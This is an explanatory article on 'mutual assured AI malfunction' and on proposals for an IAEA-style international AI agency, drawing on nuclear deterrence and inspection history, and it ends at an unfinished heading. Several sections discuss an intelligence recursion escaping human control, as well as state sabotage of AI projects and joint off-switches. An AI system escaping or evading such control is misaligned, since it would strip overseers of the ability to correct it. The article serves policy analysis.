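# Mutual assured AI malfunction and proposals for an international AI agency

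## The risks at issue and the nuclear ideas the proposals borrow

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and an international AI agency are two proposed ways to stop states from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. MAIM is a standoff in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body that sets rules for advanced AI and checks compliance with them. Its advocates usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Some want it to police a halt treaty, which would forbid developing superintelligence until states agree that it is safe. Most of the vocabulary and many of the disagreements come from nuclear strategy and inspection.

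### Three dangers

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist the leader militarily or politically. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (a founder of the data company Scale AI) describe how AI might give a state such a lead. If the state could track every missile submarine or locate every mobile launcher, its rivals might be unable to retaliate after a first strike. A missile defence that could stop any surviving missiles would have the same effect. They present these as possibilities, not forecasts. They worry more that superintelligence would speed up all military research at once.

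*Superintelligence Strategy* is most concerned about intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which many AI systems design their successors. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. By simple multiplication, 10,000 copies would give their owner the labour of a million researchers. Even if all those copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. A state that began that year one year ahead of its rival would end it ten years ahead, provided the rival kept to the old pace.

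Loss of control is the second danger, and it threatens the leader as much as anyone. People might hand over decisions bit by bit until they could no longer take them back, or someone might release a dangerous system on purpose. A recursion might also advance too fast for its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start a recursion at full speed, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without running the real risk. This is a judgement without measurements behind it, but their point that competition can lead people to accept more risk does not depend on it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who fear defeat by a rival might accept a 10 percent risk, about thirty thousand times Compton's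 limit.

The third danger is a war that starts from fear of the other two, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from becoming stronger later. Such attacks have been contemplated before. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack happened. A government only has to believe that a rival is about to build superintelligence for this danger to arise, even if superintelligence is far off or impossible.

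By 2026 such worries had reached government institutions. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, some AI systems without bioweapons safeguards were already outscoring experts on many virology benchmarks in 2025, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. In January 2026 the in-house quarterly of Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists built the first atomic bombs, published *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history of early nuclear diplomacy that ends with a discussion of AI. Summerscales quotes the historian Nic Lewis, who asks whether AI has now reached its own September 1945.

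### Why frontier AI needs large buildings

Compute is the processing done by specialised processors called AI chips, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Because AI chips differ in speed, analysts often measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A data centre houses the chips with their power supply and cooling. Developers train frontier models, which are among the most capable of their day, by running a very large number of chips together.

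More compute has reliably produced better models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's training compute and its performance on standard benchmarks, and scaling trends that have held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Few companies can make the necessary chips, and most of these chips sit in large data centres that satellites can observe. A state could build a data centre underground, but the paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Inspectors would therefore face declared facilities, which a state has reported to them, and possibly covert facilities, which it has hidden.

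Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, but the comparison has limits. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw nuclear lessons for AI. Among other differences, she reports that chips emit no radiation for a detector to pick up, and that a finished model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can leak and spread in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel.

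A scarce input can also stop being a bottleneck. Planners in 1946 thought uranium ore was rare enough to control at the mine. Summerscales recounts that by the 1950s it had proved more abundant, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. Compute could similarly become less of a bottleneck if better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this, but place it in "the far future".

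### Mutual assured destruction and red lines

In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given in San Francisco on 18 September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike (McNamara, 1967). The ability must be real, and the aggressor must believe in it. He said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, and that 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The United States could therefore lose about four-fifths of those weapons and still retaliate on this scale, if the rest got through.

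The opposite condition is a first-strike capability, which McNamara took to mean the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. When two states can each assure the other's destruction and neither has a first-strike capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither state can gain by attacking or needs to trust the other, and McNamara called the question of Soviet intentions "in a sense" irrelevant.

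MAD is deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by threatening costs beyond the act itself. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as a good lock does. Although the name MAIM echoes MAD, its proponents mostly have denial in mind. A maiming attack is any attack that aims to disable a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to a strike on a data centre. It makes the project fail rather than destroying the rival's cities. Punishment comes in only at the top of the scale, where Hendrycks and colleagues include threats against assets unrelated to AI. MAD's record, good or bad, is therefore not direct evidence of how well MAIM would work.

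Either kind of deterrence needs a red line, an act that states declare or understand will trigger a response. Under MAD that act is a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, but in AI it might be a research programme in a building that also serves ordinary customers. Deterrence also benefits from an escalation ladder, a list of responses, ordered from mild to severe, that both sides know. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes and wider hostilities. A state that knows the ladder is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on one project for the start of a general war.

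### The ABM Treaty: vulnerability on purpose

In June 1967, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey, McNamara told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). McNamara argued that if one side could stop most incoming missiles, the other could no longer count on retaliating and would build more missiles to compensate. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". In the speech covered by the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he predicted such a Soviet build-up in response to a heavy American system, even though he was also announcing an American deployment.

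Five years later the two governments wrote the argument into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972, which prohibited nationwide missile defence. As the Department of State (1972) explained to President Nixon, each side could defend its capital and one field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart. The treaty banned sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, and it defined an ABM system by its function so that the definition would also cover new technologies.

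Each side checked the other by its own means, including satellites, rather than through inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. A joint commission took up doubtful cases. This could work because the permitted launchers and radars were large and stayed in one place.

The arrangement lasted about thirty years. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that a later limit cut each side to a single site, and that the United States withdrew in June 2002, six months after giving notice. Hendrycks and colleagues want an AI counterpart, in which powers agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each stays open to sabotage. The precedent shows that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, but also that one of them can later withdraw.

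### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, twenty-six years before the ABM Treaty, the United States proposed a far more ambitious form of nuclear control. That March, a committee under Dean Acheson and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as the board's physicist, recommended an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and hold a monopoly over dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June.

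Baruch (1946) argued in *The Baruch Plan* that inspection would be simpler if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant. Anyone else running one would give an "unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have to guess at motives. He conceded that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast" and would need regular revision.

Baruch added guaranteed penalties for violators, which no great power could use its Security Council veto to block. His reason was how quickly a violator might build a bomb. He estimated that a new country would need several years to build one from scratch, but that a country that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less with secret preparation. Analysts now call this breakout, which means moving quickly from permitted activity to the forbidden capability before others can respond. The plan would introduce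 control in stages, and the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and then discussing how to verify the ban. He also refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union abstained when the American plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Accounts differ on why the Baruch Plan failed. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* holds that the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously, and quotes a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". Boudreaux and co-authors, whose work Hatz reviews, stress instead that the plan looked like an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. The Soviet documents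 in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* complicate both accounts because they show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

Why the plan failed matters for AI. If it failed because its terms were unequal, a fairer draft might succeed today, but if Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, no draft would have worked. The Soviets were running a crash programme throughout, helped by espionage at Los Alamos, which seems to favour the second explanation. But the American terms gave Moscow a good public reason to refuse, and one failed negotiation is not enough to show which cause was decisive.

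### How the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty work

The IAEA began work in 1957 as what Summerscales calls a weaker version of Baruch's Authority, with oversight rather than ownership as its main task. Under its safeguards, it uses declarations, accounting and inspections to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Under the IAEA's Statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the agency safeguards what it has supplied and otherwise acts at the request of states. Joining the IAEA therefore does not by itself open a country's reactors to inspectors. The obligation to accept inspections comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article III, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) notes, requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards.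 The recognised nuclear powers have no such duty. This is an uncomfortable precedent for an AI agency, since an agreement on superintelligence would have to bind the leading powers first.

A state routinely declares its nuclear material and facilities and keeps accounts, which inspectors check against what they find. Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out what happens if they find non-compliance. The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance. If the Board concludes that non-compliance has occurred, it must also inform all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* notes that the word "shall" appears at each step, which makes the sequence look automatic, but it describes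 the sequence under the heading "Reporting in Theory". The Board decides by vote, usually by simple majority, so governments as well as inspectors judge whether a state has complied.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes this as the first such referral of Iran in 20 years. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and that Russia and China voted against. The majority could outvote them on the Board, but either country can block a penalty alone in the Security Council, which is the problem Baruch wanted to remove.

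Deterrence and inspection are more closely linked than they appear in this history. According to Boudreaux and co-authors, the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. If that is right, an AI agency might have to wait for something like MAIM. It might equally mean that states could skip the standoff if they recognized their shared vulnerability some other way.

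### Four tests

The nuclear record suggests three questions to ask of every AI proposal. The first is whether it would slow dangerous development. Mutual vulnerability did not stop the nuclear arms race, in which states built well over 50,000 weapons. The second is whether others can check that a state is complying. Satellites could be used to count missile launchers, but they cannot show what a chip is computing. The third is whether anyone can respond to a breach before breakout, even if the violator's allies object.

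The last question is whether the proposal makes war less likely. A proposal that does well on the previous question can do badly on this one, because a credible threat to bomb a rival's data centre provides a response to a breach but could also start a war.

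## The case for deterrence by mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, and that a government that knew this would have much less reason to try to build it. They explain why states would have both the motive and the means to intervene, then advise states on how to keep the standoff from turning into a war.

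### Why a rival would intervene

A rival's intelligence recursion could end in a decisive strategic advantage or in a loss of control. Another government would want to prevent both outcomes, whichever it thought more likely. Even if it dismissed loss of control as science fiction, it would still have to fear a rival that succeeded. It could safely wait only if it expected the project to produce neither outcome.

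In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They expect even allies to object to a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, because allies would suffer too if it escaped control. In a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that the three most cited AI researchers, whom he named as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, share his concern that people might lose control of such a process.

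Some critics doubt that any state could get so far ahead. The analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Schmidt puts China half a year behind, according to the article *Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року* ("China is only half a year behind us in AI") on the Ukrainian news site ZN.ua. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that no rival could close.

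Their answer makes the case for MAIM depend on how fast a recursion would run. It must be fast enough to turn a small lead into dominance, but slow enough for a rival to notice and stop it. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years. Both figures are forecasts, since nobody has yet observed a fully autonomous recursion.

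Abecassis, Wildeford and Delaney also question whether governments would have the foresight to act. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary bureaucratic habit would be enough, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, and neither needs a theory of superintelligence to start. This is a good argument that states will spy and prepare, but a weaker one that a president would order an attack on another nuclear power's data centre because of a forecast.

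### Why large projects are easy targets

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that nobody could run a secret Manhattan Project today, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

A project also has weaknesses that satellites cannot detect. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax", and they think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could try to secure itself against foreign intelligence services, but Hendrycks expects that to take many years. It might also have to require security clearances and dismiss its Chinese researchers, which would slow its work.

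The obvious defence against missiles is to build data centres underground. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this is possible, but argue that it would be self-defeating because they estimate construction would take three to five times as long. If an ordinary data centre took two years to build, an underground one would take six to ten. A state trying to win a race would slow itself down and have less money for chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would also be a hard engineering problem, as would replacing its chips when better ones came out.

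Burial would also protect against only one kind of attack. Hackers could still get in through the network, and an employee who worked for a rival could still enter the site. Rivals would have years to sabotage the construction, or to threaten something else the builder valued until it stopped building. These points apply less well to a state that started digging early and expected to need the site for decades than to one in a hurry.

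### Up the escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues place espionage at the bottom of the escalation ladder. A state has to know what a rival is building, and how far along it is, before it can decide whether to interfere. Espionage does not damage the project, and the great powers already spy on one another.

The next step in escalation is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker secretly spoils the work so that the developer ends up with a disappointing model. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares it with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might never be sure that sabotage had occurred.

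If covert sabotage is too slow or too weak, a state can move to an overt cyberattack, disrupting the data centre or its power supply and accepting that the victim will notice. The next step is a kinetic strike, a physical attack on the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think some leaders would consider one if everything else had failed, but they call it probably unnecessary, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless". The last step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI or moves up the military escalation ladders that already exist between the powers.

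Hendrycks and Khoja want each step up the ladder both to do damage and to signal to the rival that its project is causing more alarm and that worse could follow. If talks had failed to settle what was unacceptable, an early attack would show the rival that it had crossed a line. Covert sabotage serves this purpose badly, because a developer who blames a failed training run on a software fault loses time but receives no warning. A state may therefore have to choose between keeping an attack deniable and using it as a warning.

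### Why the authors call it the default

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues, under the heading "MAIM Is the Default Regime", that the standoff needs no treaty or decision to create it, because large AI projects are already vulnerable and states already have intelligence services and cyber forces. In this account, governments need only recognise the situation, and the likely result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

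This resembles the position McNamara described in 1967, when both superpowers were vulnerable although neither had chosen to be. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that MAIM would not replace nuclear deterrence and that the same states would be subject to both.

### Keeping the standoff stable

Vulnerability alone did not keep nuclear deterrence stable, and the two superpowers eventually negotiated the ABM Treaty to preserve deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM would also need measures to keep it stable, and they propose several.

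*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states should make the escalation ladder known in advance, so that a rival does not misread limited sabotage. It adds that this works only between governments that weigh consequences, and therefore proposes keeping large stocks of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which the threat of escalation may not deter.

They also want large data centres far from cities. Cold War planners developed the idea of city avoidance, which meant aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of populations. A remote data centre would let an attacker disable a project without endangering a city. Hendrycks extended the point to electricity in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, saying that an attack on a power plant is far more provocative if the plant also serves a city.

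The promise not to fortify data centres is the measure taken most directly from the ABM Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even a rumour of fortification could alarm a rival, because it would suggest that the builder was preparing to ignore threats. But they also want to stop criminals from stealing dangerous models, and the locks and network defences that do this also keep out a rival's saboteurs. An agreement would have to permit enough security to stop thieves while leaving data centres open to sabotage by a great power.

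Another measure is to separate dangerous projects from ordinary services. Most data centres run products for consumers and businesses, and a frightened state that could not tell which ones were using AI to automate AI research might attack them all. The authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, rather than rely on spies alone. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Later, AI systems might do some of the inspections by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complied, although the authors call this speculative.

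A joint off-switch would go further, because it would let rivals shut down a dangerous project without attacking it. If either state could use the switch alone, each would hold power over a valuable part of the other's economy. If both had to agree, the state running the project could refuse, which is the veto problem that Baruch tried to remove in 1946.

Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so that they would not have to fall back on missiles. In the Frazier interview, Hendrycks urged the United States to do this and to spy more on foreign projects, and said that China hardly needed to, since American AI companies were "basically an open book". But better cyber weapons might also make a worried government more willing to attack, since an attack would seem to carry little risk.

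### The strategies they reject

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as an alternative to three other approaches. It dismisses the most permissive one, in which governments place no restrictions on AI companies, chips or models, as no strategy at all from a national security standpoint. It discusses the other two, a voluntary moratorium and a monopoly, in more detail.

Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would pause either at once or when tests showed that a model had a hazardous ability, such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want exactly these abilities. A state would also have no way to check that its rival had stopped, so each would suspect the other of working in secret and carry on. Hendrycks does not expect companies to stop on their own either. He told Frazier and colleagues that competitive pressure largely determines what companies do, and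 that states should steer the competition into fields such as robotics, chips and drones.

These objections apply to a pause that rests on trust, but not to a halt that inspectors could verify and states could enforce. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for such a halt. They say wary rivals would be unlikely to accept one without a robust way to detect and stop violations, and they offer MAIM as a source of that enforcement.

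In the monopoly strategy, a single project would reach superintelligence first and keep its lead. The best-known version is the American Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission suggested. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine it as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. China would see the compound from space and understand its purpose. The plan works only if China then waits to see whether it will face American dominance or a loss of control over the AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not believe it would.

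*Superintelligence Strategy* also considers how such a project could turn out, including an outcome in which the United States keeps control but never reaches superintelligence. Beijing would still treat the attempt as a serious provocation, so Washington would have harmed relations with China for little gain. An international consortium to build advanced AI would be less provocative. The paper describes this as a variant of the monopoly strategy, reminiscent of the Baruch Plan, but says it has interested policymakers less.

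### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAD depends on the threat of retaliation, but Hendrycks and Khoja explain that under MAIM, states would act before being attacked, disrupting a superintelligence project as soon as they saw it as an imminent threat.

Several requirements of nuclear deterrence then no longer apply. A state does not need forces that can survive a first strike, because it does not plan to retaliate. The victim also does not need to know who attacked it. A developer who expects someone to sabotage the project has a reason to hold back whether or not the saboteur can be identified, which answers Wildeford and Delaney's objection that cyberattacks are hard to trace.

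MAIM also has a different standard of success from nuclear deterrence, which has failed once anyone uses a nuclear weapon. MAIM could involve years of low-level sabotage and still achieve what its proponents want, as long as nobody reached superintelligence and the sabotage did not grow into a war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for "some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

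Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a state. The state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may decide that it has nothing to lose by trying. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The threat of sabotage would force the state to spend money on protection instead of research, and might push it away from the riskiest methods. If it carried on regardless, others would have clear evidence of its intentions. This is a reasonable answer, but it is a more modest claim than saying that nobody would dare to try. To make a state risk losing more than the project, a rival would also have to threaten punishment, which is at the top of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

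Strategists usually use "pre-emption" for a strike against an attack that is about to happen, and "prevention" for a strike to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. An AI project that has not yet produced a weapon looks more like a target for prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that the threat is imminent because a recursion could lead to dominance so quickly. Their own example, American action against Iran's nuclear programme, was closer to prevention. It was also one-sided, since Iran could not do the same to the American arsenal. The example is evidence that states will sabotage a feared technology, but not that two nuclear powers could do this to each other and stay at peace.

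### A prediction and a recommendation

The case for MAIM combines a prediction that states will sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence, whether or not anyone approves, with a recommendation that they accept this, prepare for it and make it orderly. A reader can accept either without the other. For example, someone might expect sabotage but think governments should work to prevent it, or doubt that governments would ever carry it out but wish that they would.

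In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he was not claiming China already thought in these terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a stronger claim, that the world is already approaching such a standoff.

In the original paper, MAIM was the default. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack without agreed signals or limits, and using MAIM for the managed version that their measures are supposed to produce.

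Rehman and his colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but blame the race to superintelligence and say that MAIM would make such mistakes less likely. Their defence depends on the prediction that states will attack anyway, in which case rules and warnings should help. If states would otherwise have left one another's data centres alone, a campaign to make them plan attacks could create the danger it is meant to manage. The evidence so far is mostly ordinary espionage and the precedent of Iran, and it does not settle whether states would attack anyway.

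Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the recommendation on moral grounds, against the objection from Rehman's group that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and that a state sabotaging it is defending itself. They admit that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change, and say that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

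The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, has promoted MAIM as a strategy for governments. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #49* refers to governments "adopting" deterrence through MAIM, and in a statement on its advocacy arm's website, the center says that "policymakers must put this strategy into action". Similar but less mutual plans have since appeared. In September 2026, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) reported on proposals by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, who treats sabotage and then strikes as options for American policy. A government could adopt that half of MAIM without the other half, under which it would leave its own data centres exposed.

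### What the authors have said since

Hendrycks has remained MAIM's main public defender. When Frazier asked him in March 2025 whether he was sleeping better, he said that there was now "more of a strategy", but he still put the chance of a catastrophe at about 50 percent, down from 80 percent some years earlier.

Schmidt's later remarks are harder to reconcile with the paper. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he said that the servers that run military AI are legitimate targets and that their owners must physically harden them. The source is uncutnews.ch's *Algorithmische Kriegsführung ist die Zukunft*, a German repost of an article from another site, so the wording may not be exact. He was talking about battlefield AI, not a bid for superintelligence, and he may see no contradiction. But a rival might not be able to tell which of the two a newly fortified data centre was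 for.

Wang has moved from Scale AI to Meta, where he is chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, the kind of project that rival states would watch under MAIM. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay on X, which the American broadcaster VOA identifies as "Superintelligence is Arriving". Much of it agrees with the fears of 2025. According to Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, Wang expects AI to automate AI research and speed up weapons research. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that people could keep control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

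He proposes a different remedy. He wants the whole industry to leave its "default path", and he calls it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only task is to make it safe. In a second post the next day, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that "leaders and leadership matter more than ever". He also noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all AI companies to use most of their compute for serving customers instead of for recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks, by contrast, had told Frazier that company leaders have little freedom to resist competition and that the useful pressure is on governments.

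None of these press accounts reports that Wang mentioned sabotage or MAIM. An appeal to fellow executives would be an odd place to discuss cyberattacks on data centres, so the omission is not a retraction. Others have drawn stronger conclusions from the essay than Wang did. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it with a call to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

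## The case for an international agency that inspects and certifies

Under MAIM, states would spy on a rival's AI project and sabotage it if they became alarmed. Supporters of an international AI agency would rather send inspectors, with the host government's consent, and agree in advance on the consequences for breaking the rules. AI companies could keep building more capable models as long as they met common safety standards. Under a halt treaty, by contrast, inspectors would check that nobody was building superintelligence.

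### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, OpenAI called for a body like the IAEA. According to TRT World, OpenAI said that such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Only governments could grant such powers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the following month that he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that "only member states can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations".

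In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues described four possible institutions. A commission would build expert agreement on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. A partnership between governments and companies would widen access to advanced AI, and a safety project would bring leading researchers together to work on making it safe. Only the governance organisation would do anything like the IAEA's inspections. But the access partnership could help recruit members, since most countries have no frontier AI companies and might otherwise take on rules and get little in return.

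In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. In aviation, an international body similarly audits each country's aviation authority, which supervises the airlines. The AI organization would examine a country's rules and how well its regulator enforced them, so it would need to see few company secrets. It could not give orders to a company, but if it withheld a country's certificate, other members could refuse to import goods made with the help of that country's AI or to sell the country AI chips.

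Governments would probably accept this plan more readily than foreign inspectors in a laboratory, but it relies on honest national regulators. That is a fair assumption when a government wants safe airlines, but a poor one when it is secretly racing to superintelligence, because the regulator would answer to the government running the project. Trager and colleagues were writing about civilian AI, which their plan suits better than a military race.

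### An IAEA for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed an agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. Belfield thinks his plan differs from Trager's only in degree, since his agency would also build on national regulation.

The national rules would apply to training runs above a compute threshold, which several governments had set at around 10^26 FLOP when Belfield was writing. Compute is a rough substitute for what a model can do, but regulators can measure it before training, while people often discover a model's abilities only afterwards. A company planning a run above the threshold would notify its government and, in time, might have to show that the run was acceptably safe before starting. The government would also set security standards, audit large data centres for unreported runs and decide whether the finished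 model was safe to release. It could halt a run that broke the rules.

Belfield's International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent and check that countries applied them. It would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, because he wants it to have the IAEA's "dual mandate" of spreading a technology while guarding against its misuse. Poorer countries might get computing infrastructure and training, and all members would get some assurance that others were not gaining an advantage by applying the rules less strictly.

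The agency would begin with very limited access, using independent auditors' reports to compare companies' published safety policies with what they actually did. It might then monitor chips remotely, with cryptographic methods that would not reveal what the chips were computing. Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. Belfield's argument for this caution is commercial. In the 1990s, American drug companies feared for their trade secrets and lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons.

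In this design the agency would have hardly any power to give orders. National governments would approve and halt training runs, and the agency would judge whether each government met the common standard. Belfield also says the agency would promote frontier AI and not try to prevent it. That limits how much the design would slow dangerous development. The design could stop a reckless or secret project. But if an intelligence recursion is dangerous even when a careful company runs it, inspections would help only if the standards forbade the recursion.

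### Chips as the reward for compliance

Belfield would enforce the agency's standards through a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the NPT. Article III of that treaty bars members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear states that lack IAEA safeguards. Members of the chips agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country that later met the standard could start buying again.

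Chips have some advantages over uranium for this purpose. New generations arrive so quickly that a country cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling old ones. The supply chain is also unusually narrow. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the international list of nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of countries could run the agreement. A registry of who owns which chips could start with reports from just six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the agreement would cover only about one chip in 400,000, so ordinary buyers would notice little.

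Exporting countries could refuse to sell chips without asking the Security Council, which would partly avoid the veto problem that worried Baruch. But the penalty would be slow because the country would keep the chips it already had, and a government close to superintelligence might gamble on finishing before the shortage hurt. Belfield mentions chips that would stop working without regular digital authorisation. Withholding that authorisation would work much faster, if engineers could make the chips secure.

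Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would give excluded countries a reason to smuggle chips, find training methods that use less compute, and build their own chip industries, but he replies that American export controls, which began in October 2022, already do. In 2024, he wrote that most assessments found that smuggling was small and that self-sufficiency was years, if not decades, away. His answer holds only while compute remains a bottleneck, and he admits that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if that changed, for example because developers learned to spread training across many sites.

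Some countries would object that the chips agreement is unfair, because it could divide states into haves and have-nots, as the NPT does. Belfield expected that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI, might resent it. Hatz found the same worry in her review of nuclear lessons for AI. One plan she discusses, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", combines domestic regulation and joint restrictions on what non-members can buy with a commitment to share AI's benefits broadly, which is meant to soften the division.

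### An agency without China

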